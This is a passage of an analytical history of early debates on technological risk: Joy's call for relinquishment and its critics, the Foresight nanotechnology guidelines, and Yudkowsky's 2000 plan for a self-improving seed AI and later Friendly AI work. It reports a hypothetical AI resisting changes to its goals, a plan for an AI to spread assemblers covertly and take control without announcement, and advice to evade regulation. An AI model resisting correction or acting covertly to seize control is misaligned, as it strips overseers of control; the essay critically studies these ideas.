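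Joy concluded that the remaining option was what he called relinquishment, in which people would hold back the most dangerous technologies by agreeing not to pursue "certain kinds of knowledge". He never listed the kinds. He did not want to end all genetic engineering, since he approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A if its developers took proper care. He wrote that people would understand what to relinquish if they could agree as a species on what they wanted, which postpones the hardest question. Most of his critics assumed that he meant giving up whole fields of research.

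Joy said that enforcement would require inspecting computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. Companies would need new legal protection for their trade secrets before they would let inspectors in. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also recognized that inspection gets harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work, and in these fields the two look very much alike. He mentioned unpublished patents to Salon as a possibility, but said the idea reminded him of Kafka and might make things worse.

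His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. The United States had concluded that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. His example of failure was the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United Nations never adopted it, and within ten years both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

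The biological precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention has no inspections, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, but they work from a list of named chemicals and declared factories, and Joy offered no such list for the technologies he wanted to restrict. Both treaties banned weapons, while biologists and chemists carried on with nearly all their research. The treaties are therefore better precedents for banning particular products than for limiting knowledge.

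In an interview for Markoff's (2000) news report on the essay, Joy himself said he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought such technologies impossible. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, said that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much to give up at once. He thought that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was neither possible nor right. He argued that thousands of separate projects were leading to nanotechnology as every industry moved towards smaller parts, so there was no single programme to stop. Stopping biotechnology would mean telling millions of people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments. He also warned that a country that gave up such technologies would commit "economic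 suicide", and that the research would go underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

The last argument conflicts with the first. To support his claim that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski again, this time with approval. Kaczynski argues there that advanced medicine depends on progress in many sciences and on a rich, technologically progressive society. If nanotechnology depends on the rest of industry to the same degree, a hidden group cut off from that industry would find it very hard to develop. The warning about underground research is more convincing for engineered viruses, which a small laboratory might produce with existing methods.

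Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and would use the broadcast architecture to control any other self-copying machines. Regulators would oversee the work, researchers would develop defences against each technology, and police would use computers to watch for misuse. He acknowledged that this surveillance would threaten privacy, which is also one of the main drawbacks of Joy's plan.

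He took some comfort from computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses are not lethal by arguing that this makes people more willing to release them and defenders less careful. He expected a far more intense response to something deadly. He may be right, but low average damage is little reassurance when the worst single case could kill everyone.

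Joy answered that attackers have a basic advantage. He told Walker that no single action can protect people against all viruses, so defenders have to stop each one, including those they have never seen. He made the same point to Salon by comparing the attacker to a burglar, who can look for the one house with a broken alarm, while every owner needs an alarm that works. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone. But defenders do not have to stop every virus if they can contain an outbreak. A ban also has the same weakness as defence, because one hidden laboratory could defeat it.

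### Max More's objections

Max More, the founder of Extropianism, was much angrier. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of ignoring years of work on these problems by transhumanists and by the Foresight Institute. (More himself wrote that Joy's alarm began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec. It was Searle.)

Max More thought relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to it. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he thought they had little hope of stopping technologies that also promised wealth and health. If only responsible people stopped, less responsible people would get ahead. He concluded that open societies should speed up and put more effort into defences.

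The nuclear example only partly supports Joy's case. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, more than half a century after the first test, partly because of controls on materials. But Joy argued that the new technologies would not need such materials, so he could take little reassurance from this.

More also thought relinquishment was wrong. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Joy's proposal would make sense if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and did little harm. More thought its chance of success was "practically zero" and the harm would be enormous, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies could cure. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity.

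The comparison with Pascal is partly fair, since the case for a ban does depend on how likely it is to work and what people would give up. "Serial extinction" is misleading because when individuals die, others carry on and may find the cures later, but after a real extinction nobody can. More added that he would value the unrestricted search for knowledge even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival. He was entitled to accept that risk for himself, but everyone else would share it.

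More almost reversed Joy's priorities among the three technologies. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although it was the only one that laboratories were already using to alter living things. Much like Kurzweil, he recommended that people absorb AI into their bodies and organisations as quickly as possible, so that there would be no separate rival to fear.

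### Dertouzos on foresight

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought Joy and Kurzweil both claimed to know too much. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he pointed out that engineers seldom foresee what their inventions will do. The American defence department paid for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share expensive machines, and nobody expected the web. He argued that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, so they could hardly judge technologies in advance, as Joy wanted. He also argued that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter.

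That was a reasonable criticism of forecasts that relied on hardware alone. But if people cannot foresee the results of research, they cannot know that it is safe either. Dertouzos advised researchers to continue and to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", which requires the foresight he said people lacked. The first clear sign of danger from something that copies itself might come after its release.

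Kurzweil wrote to the magazine to disagree, and it published his exchange with Dertouzos as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil argued that people can see the danger of every college biology laboratory being able to make new pathogens without predicting every use of a technology. Dertouzos replied that the ratio of good to evil uses depends on the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same over time. Even if he was right, Joy was concerned about how much harm each evil person could do, and the same number of murderers would be more dangerous if each could start an epidemic.

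### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of looking at technology and leaving out society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that people in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, accidents, regulators and treaties slowed the industry "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid (2001) expanded the argument in *Don't Count Society Out*, noting that experts in 1974 were still predicting 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were actually about 100.

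Their more recent example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers and governments turned against it. The company that licensed StarLink, an engineered corn, earned less than $1 million from it, then faced hundreds of millions in costs when the corn contaminated other grain. These cases count against More and Kurzweil as well as Joy. If public opposition can hold back a profitable technology, restraint is possible despite commercial pressure.

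They also questioned whether self-copying things would spread without limit. A replicator depends on its surroundings, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. People can also change those surroundings, as they did with sanitation and quarantine. The economist Thomas Malthus had warned that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food supplies grew only ninefold, but population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid thought exaggerated warnings could do harm, since Malthus's had helped justify harsh laws against the poor, and fear of new technologies might lead people to give up civil liberties.

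All this makes total destruction less likely than Joy implied, but most of Brown and Duguid's examples involve harm that people could see and survive. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Joy feared that the first serious accident might be too large or spread too fast for society to respond. Warnings like his are also part of how society responds, as Brown and Duguid acknowledged when they said people should be grateful to him.

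Brown and Duguid's dismissal of robots has aged badly. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. The AI systems of the 2020s learn from enormous amounts of text and converse fluently. Brown and Duguid had accused futurists of simple extrapolation, but they made the same mistake by assuming that slow progress would continue.

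### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute had started on a practical version of narrow relinquishment before Joy's essay appeared. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler and eleven others drafted guidelines for nanotechnology. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making the machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Designers should also encrypt each machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it and the machines could not evolve.

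The guidelines were voluntary at first. They were modelled on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. The institute invited Joy to a discussion of the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to buy insurance so that they would bear some of the cost of the risks they took. The June 2000 version included insurance discounts for organisations that complied.

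The participants did not endorse a treaty because they reasoned that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. This objection applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines, which dangerous people can ignore without breaking the law. The participants hoped that later versions of the guidelines would be specific enough for governments to enforce, with random inspections and heavy penalties.

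The case for the central rule became stronger when nanotechnologists concluded that they did not need free-living replicators. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, explained that a factory of specialised tiny machines could make large products even if no single machine could copy itself. If so, engineers lose almost nothing by giving up the most dangerous design. Jacobstein conceded that determined terrorists might still, with considerable difficulty, build such replicators, so the guidelines protect mainly against accidents. Nobody has yet built the machines that the guidelines describe, and the guidelines do not cover how to control an intelligent machine.

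By 2003 Joy had moved closer to his critics. He told Reiss that scientists should police themselves instead of leaving it to governments, and that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". This was close to what Bostrom had begun to call differential technological development. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* said Joy's proposal sounded right. Joy had drafted two books to follow the essay. He thought the first, a warning, was unnecessary after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and he held back the second because he was not satisfied with its prescriptions.

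### Joy's proposal and the 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* whose signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. Their proposal was narrower than Joy's, which covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including basic research, and it would leave other AI research alone. It was also more specific, since Joy did not say exactly what he would ban or what would justify lifting the ban.

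Joy gave more thought to enforcement than the brief statement does. Inspectors would probably have an easier job in 2025 than the one he imagined, because companies train the most capable AI systems in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a home computer. That advantage will shrink if better methods reduce the computing power required. The signers also face the difficulty Vinge raised about intermediate steps. If researchers cannot tell in advance which improvement will produce superintelligence, a ban has to stop them at some earlier point, which the statement does not specify.

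## Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to reach superintelligence by 2010

In July 2000, three months after Joy asked people to give up some kinds of research, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded an institute to build a superintelligence as soon as they could. Yudkowsky agreed with Joy that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he thought a superintelligent machine was the best protection against it. He had wanted to hurry since 1996, and by 2000 he saw speed as a safety measure. He later became one of the best-known opponents of building such machines.

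### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky got the idea from a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he read in the book that the world would pass beyond human understanding, decided that Vinge was right, and then knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it that November in *Sites* and said it explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

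The essay illustrated how fast things might go. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the passage as it stood in 2005. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AIs as capable as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so they can do two years' work in one, and the doubling after that takes six months:

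2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. In the passage, Yudkowsky also gave 2021 as the date when computers would match the brain's processing power, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

The sum is four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years. The illustration also counts only thinking time. If builders need a year to put up a chip factory, designers who think faster would not shorten that year.

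When Hanson, who doubted the case for sudden growth, quoted the illustration, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* that he had meant to introduce the idea of positive feedback, not to give a technical argument. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. Three years later, a reader assumed a doubling time of 18 months starting in March 2001 and calculated that computing speed would become infinite in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* that the passage was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that the process could start only once AIs equalled human researchers.

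In 1998 Yudkowsky called the illustration pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI with superhuman scientific ability. In 2001 he wrote that a human-equivalent AI would probably take off within a couple of weeks.

Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, who extrapolated trends, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project. With a good part of the existing internet instead, he thought he might need ten. Nobody could check this belief against trend data, and he had not built anything like it.

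Yudkowsky already thought that knowledge could substitute for computing power. In 2001 he wrote that any profitable business could probably have afforded the hardware to start developing AI as early as 1995, if it had known how. He thought builders who did not know what to do would probably need far more computing power than the human brain has. Twenty years later, he made much the same point against brain-based forecasts.

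### A deadline for beating nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, revised during 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010 for superintelligence, but preferred 2005. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for reaching superintelligence before "other, more destructive technologies", above all nanotechnology, and not as the most likely date.

To find the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, assuming that none of the others came first and speeded it up:

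| Technology | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Human-designed AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking brains to computers | 2020 |
| Useful work by people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

Yudkowsky described these as best guesses. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, combined it with other experts' guesses, and moved the date forward after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He estimated that, without intervention, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI and thirty years before uploading. He thought people could speed up AI fairly easily, but that uploading had no realistic chance of catching up. He also considered AI easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence, while Vinge thought the opposite.

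Even 2010 was a poor target on these figures. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by then, so a team that finished in 2010 would lose the race about half the time. An estimate he made slightly earlier centred on 2012, with a 65% chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2007 and 2015. Shifting that range two years earlier, and splitting the remaining probability evenly on either side, gives roughly a one in six chance that nanotechnology arrives before 2005. A 2005 target would therefore be much safer, if it were achievable.

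Yudkowsky had no technical reason to think superintelligence was achievable by 2010. He allowed about four years to start an AI industry, admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic", and wrote that it should be possible to do the rest, including designing the superintelligence, in six years. He thought it pointless to schedule those later stages in advance, so he left the hardest part of the project whatever time remained before the deadline.

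Yudkowsky worried more about war than about escaped replicators. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as possible, keep others from getting them, and use them for blackmail or attack. Nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war less likely, and he thought the new weapons would lack them. He predicted that most people would probably die, and perhaps all life in the Solar System would too. His whole timetable depended on this forecast, but he admitted that he found it hard to picture the steps and could not find an account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage.

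### From debugging software to superintelligence

Yudkowsky planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced promising results in areas from games to chip design.

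Yudkowsky did not believe any single team could afford to build a seed AI from nothing. He planned to get the world's programmers to do most of the work, whether or not they cared about the Singularity. He proposed a programming language called Flare, which would make it easy for programs to annotate and alter other programs, and an AI architecture called Aicore. Aicore would be open source, like the Linux operating system, so anyone could use and improve it for free. It would supply general skills such as planning and reasoning about causes, while companies and volunteers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash flow.

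Aicore would first help programmers write and debug software. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a part of the brain for vision but nothing similar for code. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that cut the cost of software could support an industry. As the tools got better at understanding programs, they would learn to rewrite them, and eventually their own code. A research team would then turn the best version into a seed AI called Elisson and quietly rent a supercomputer to run it.

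Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass through human-level intelligence quickly. The institute would ideally have a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Elisson would use the laboratory to develop full molecular nanotechnology, probably within a few days. Its assemblers would spread unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and nobody would announce what had happened before then. From that point people would stop dying, saving 150,000 lives a day.

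Yudkowsky's plan was to have an AI develop nanotechnology before anyone else did. This might have worked if the AI was trustworthy, but people outside the project would have had no say, and no one could have corrected a mistake afterwards.

The open-source stage also worked against the deadline. A free tool that made programmers much more productive would also have helped nanotechnologists and weapons designers, who use software too. Yudkowsky saw part of the problem and wrote that AI in every program could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology". He advised his readers not to hurry that stage along, but he needed wide adoption to finance the project.

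If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted people to have designs ready for survival stations in space and for a seed AI that would run on the immensely powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through huge numbers of possibilities. He called this the most effective single strategy for that situation, although the AI's builders would have understood it less well than the builders of Elisson would have understood theirs.

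### Keeping boards and governments out

A nonprofit institute would develop the first versions and eventually run the seed AI project. Yudkowsky estimated that it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years. For the final stages he wanted $100 million to $1 billion or more, which he hoped Silicon Valley's millionaires would provide.

Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that the institute's directors would lose their nerve just before the engineers ran the seed AI, and start demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted whoever knew the most about the machine to decide how it was designed. He argued that such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal on purpose, which is probably true, but doesn't rule out an engineer killing everyone by mistake.

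Yudkowsky wanted to keep the institute's directors from interfering, so he proposed publishing its accounts and letting the staff leave with the source code and set up elsewhere. He distrusted concentrated power, including his own, and did not think a vote would help, because whoever chose the voters would have the power. He proposed no comparable measures to protect everyone else from the engineers.

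Yudkowsky thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but he told his followers to oppose regulation and to be ready to evade it if it passed. He advised them to store copies of their work abroad so that the project could move to Australia or even China. If necessary, programmers could use encryption to continue anonymously. He hoped that legislators might decide not to act if they saw that the project was ready to leave.

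Joy's inspectors would have had to find people like Yudkowsky. More and Kurzweil had warned that a ban would leave research to the irresponsible, but Yudkowsky planned to go underground because he thought stopping would be irresponsible. A ban would therefore have to stop idealists as well as criminals and hostile states, and idealists may be willing to give up more to continue. His plan would still have eventually needed a supercomputer, which is much harder to hide than a programmer.

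### Intelligence and morality

Yudkowsky was willing to let a machine take over because he believed the machine would be moral. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he came to believe this. His parents used to tell him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he concluded that people who said this did not understand intelligence. When someone objected that a superintelligence might not be moral, he thought they were making the same mistake. He had worked out his own moral code by reasoning. He also thought intelligence obviously had a lot to do with ethics, since nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In this puzzle, each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.) "Surely, then," he had thought, "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality."

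The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People need intelligence to work out what is right.
2. A superintelligence would therefore work it out better than people can.
3. It would then do what is right.
4. So its designers do not have to choose the right goals for it.

The third step fails. The same intelligence that helps a person see what cooperation requires can help a swindler see when to cheat. Yudkowsky reasoned his way to a moral code because he already cared about being good, and a machine would care only if something in its design made it care. Even if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, such a mind could still pursue something else. The second step is also doubtful because it assumes that there is a single right answer, but the conclusion fails even if that assumption is correct.

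Yudkowsky took some care with the AI's goals. His plan called for an interim goal system in the second version of Aicore and a safer, more complete one in the third, with almost all the precautions that a real AI would need. He wanted these in case an early version unexpectedly became superintelligent. But he objected to "meddling" with the final machine, and he considered running it without such interference one of the risks that mature people had to accept.

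In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that superintelligences, or "Powers", would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", which might be more efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that the probabilities of the various outcomes could vary between 0% and 90% without much effect on his commitment. Moravec's attitude was similar, though he wanted people to have a long retirement first.

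Yudkowsky showed more concern for people in the 1999 plan, and wanted to share the Singularity with as many of them as possible. But he defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind able to prevent catastrophe, and failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. Billions of deaths would "probably" count as a partial failure. By these definitions, an AI that killed everyone and then flourished would not have been a complete failure.

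### When hurrying would have been safer

Yudkowsky later admitted that he had been planning to rush AI all along, and that the danger of nanotechnology only gave him a new reason. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he attributed his early attitude towards technology to his father and the science writer Jerry Pournelle, who had taught him to see its opponents as the people who would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. In 1997 or 1998 he heard other enthusiasts claim that defence against nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and while arguing he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life on Earth was at risk. He then decided that people had to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

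This is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it does not make it wrong. If one technology will probably kill everyone and another can prevent that, the second should be developed first, and delaying it leads to deaths. The plan's first rule was to avoid losing permanently. Yudkowsky argued that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI, because the fight would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

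The choice depends on two probabilities. Let N be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity before anyone builds a superintelligence, and A the chance that the superintelligence destroys humanity once someone has built it:

chance of extinction = N + (1 − N) × A

Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying reduces N from 50% to 20%. If A is zero, the chance of extinction falls by the same amount, and hurrying is clearly right. If A is 10% whether people hurry or not, the total falls from 55% to 28%. But if hurrying leaves less time to make the machine safe and raises A from 10% to 50%, the total rises from 55% to 60%. The belief that intelligence brings morality mattered so much because it removed any reason to think that haste would make AI more dangerous.

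The plan made sense only if nanotechnological weapons were about ten years away and nothing but a superintelligence could adequately defend against them. It also required that a small group could bring AI forward by a decade without bringing the weapons forward too, and that the AI would turn out well without years of work on its goals. Yudkowsky had some reason to worry about the weapons, since Drexler and others expected the technology soon, but nobody had built them by 2010, or has since. He recognised that both technologies might develop more slowly and prudently argued that people could not count on it, but he was not as cautious about the superintelligence itself.

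The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000 and lists Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky as its founders. Yudkowsky had been very reluctant to run an organisation and wanted to work on the AI himself. He soon marked much of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a private research team might build a seed AI with far fewer resources, so the institute no longer intended to work in the open and might not need an AI industry.

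When the institute became a tax-exempt charity, its announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, still gave its long-term purpose as directly bringing about the Singularity, but also listed work on Friendly AI, the design of goals that would make a machine benevolent. By August 2001, Yudkowsky no longer treated intelligence and goodness as one problem. He wrote that if the Moon were one enormous computer, he could probably "wake it up" within a week, but whether it would be friendly was "an entirely different issue".

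## Friendly AI: making benevolence a design requirement, 2001–2008

In 2000 Yudkowsky still believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. But the possibility that nothing was really right or wrong bothered him, because the machine would then have nothing to work out, and most people would still prefer to stay alive. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of his 2008 posts about his early mistakes, he recalled thinking of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably rather not die even if life was meaningless, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a machine that ignored that preference. He therefore began to design a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI.

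He thought this was a small fix to a sound plan. But it made him ask for the first time how a programmer could give a machine a goal, and the answers eventually led him to abandon the plan. He called the subject Friendly AI. The institute published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, in May 2001 and a nearly book-length treatment in June.

### The 2001 design

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human level. He thought films such as *The Matrix* gave the wrong picture of how AI might fail. Their machines resent people and rebel because screenwriters imagine what they themselves would do in the machine's place. Resentment is a complicated product of evolution, and *What is Friendly AI?* compares the idea that it might arise by itself in a program to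 pizzas growing on palm trees. Kindness would not arise by itself either, so programmers would have to build it in deliberately.

Yudkowsky (2006) later supported this with an argument from genetics. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 2^10, or 1,024, would have the full set, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of a species has the required genes, which is why people everywhere share the same emotions. AI designs have no such common inheritance, and he wrote that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

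The argument is strongest for a machine that somebody writes from scratch. The language models of the 2020s learn from huge amounts of human writing and can pick up human habits of speech and reasoning without any evolutionary history. Yudkowsky's warning still applies to them in a weaker form, since a model that writes like a kind person may not have the same motives.

Yudkowsky rejected the usual picture of an AI that wants to misbehave but is held back by rules like Asimov's. He argued that if a machine has no hostile nature, its designers have nothing to suppress. *What is Friendly AI?* compares adding such rules to charging at a supposedly locked door that turns out to be open. In his view, if the AI ever stops wanting to be friendly, the designers have already lost. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force, and he ruled out any method that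 depended on keeping it stupid or misinformed. This is a good argument against relying on restraints in the long run, but a weaker one against using them early on, when they might reveal a mistake that the programmers can still fix. His design did include layers of mistake detection and a hardware "flight recorder".

The most original part of the design was a goal system that could treat its own goals as mistaken. *What is Friendly AI?* illustrates the problem this addressed with an intelligent machine in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides it wants red cars, the machine resists letting the programmers change its goal because it predicts that it would then paint fewer cars green, which is a bad result by its present goal. This resistance requires no instinct for self-defence or dislike of programmers.

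Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the machine uncertain about its goals, much as it would be about a fact. If a programmer tells it that the sky is blue, and says the next day that the sky is purple at night, a sensible machine concludes that the programmer has corrected an error. It could learn about goals in the same way, as long as it understood that its goals came from people who can make mistakes. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the machine gives green a 90% chance of being the right colour and red 10%, and believes that programmers name the right colour 95% of the time. When they ask for red:

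chance that red is right = (0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

The machine switches to red. If it had started out completely certain of green, the 0.1 would have been zero, and no number of requests would have made it switch.

This kind of machine accepts correction only while it thinks the programmers know better, and a very intelligent one might decide that it had learned all it could from them. The programmers also have to get the rules for learning right, because a machine that misreads what they say will also misread their corrections. Yudkowsky thought the extra work was small compared with building an AI, but later considered this a serious underestimate.

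Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted developers to start working on friendliness at once. The Singularity Institute believed that true AI was possible within ten years, though it admitted that this was not a cautious forecast. Some features would also be easy to include early and hard to add later, like four-digit years in old software. He also argued that waiting would make things worse, because faster computers make AI easier to build but not easier to make friendly. On policy, *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" for the right projects with a plus sign.

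### The break in 2002

At first, Friendly AI changed Yudkowsky's plans little. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he gave up the open-source project of 1999 but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He called Friendly AI a contingency plan in case his old view of morality was wrong. This let him admit a 10% chance of error, then 20%, and repair his argument for hurrying each time. He also kept repeating the standard arguments against banning technology, although he had just dropped the assumption that AI was harmless.

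He finally gave up his old view while writing a science-fiction story about a device that made certain outcomes happen through a physical effect, without any mind behind it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described comparing this device with natural selection and human intelligence, and seeing that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. People who picture an AI as an agent with goals can easily imagine it pausing to ask whether those goals are wise, but it is much harder to imagine the device doing that.

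Yudkowsky then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and realised that, as far as it made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He dated this realisation to late 2002, but warned that his memory of those years was unreliable and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

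In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he then stopped and said "I'm not ready." He had always compared himself with rival projects and with the danger of doing nothing. Now he decided that being the world's most careful team would not help if that team still made a fatal mistake. He compared the situation to a minefield, where clever reasons for stepping somewhere do not affect whether a mine is there. The comparison is persuasive about his own project, but it assumes that standing still is safe, and in 2000 he had believed that nanotechnological weapons would probably kill everyone if he waited. Stopping made sense only because he now thought his machine would almost certainly have killed everyone too.

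He did not give up on building an AI. In a December 2002 message quoted by a reader of the post, he said he would like other organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if anyone could find at least $100 million a year. Nobody was offering that much, and computers kept getting faster.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

If programmers did learn how to give a superintelligence a stable goal, they would still have to choose one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the superintelligence should do what people would want if they were wiser. In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but disappoint him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

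He then went beyond missing facts and proposed that the AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI sees that he is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

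The AI would do this for everyone and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky described three things that could make a person's volition a poor guide:

| Term | Meaning | His example or test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The prediction is uncertain | A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The wishes contradict each other | Refusing a banana if offered one, and complaining if not |
| Distance | The person would find the result hard to accept or understand | At long distance, it is incomprehensible to the person today |

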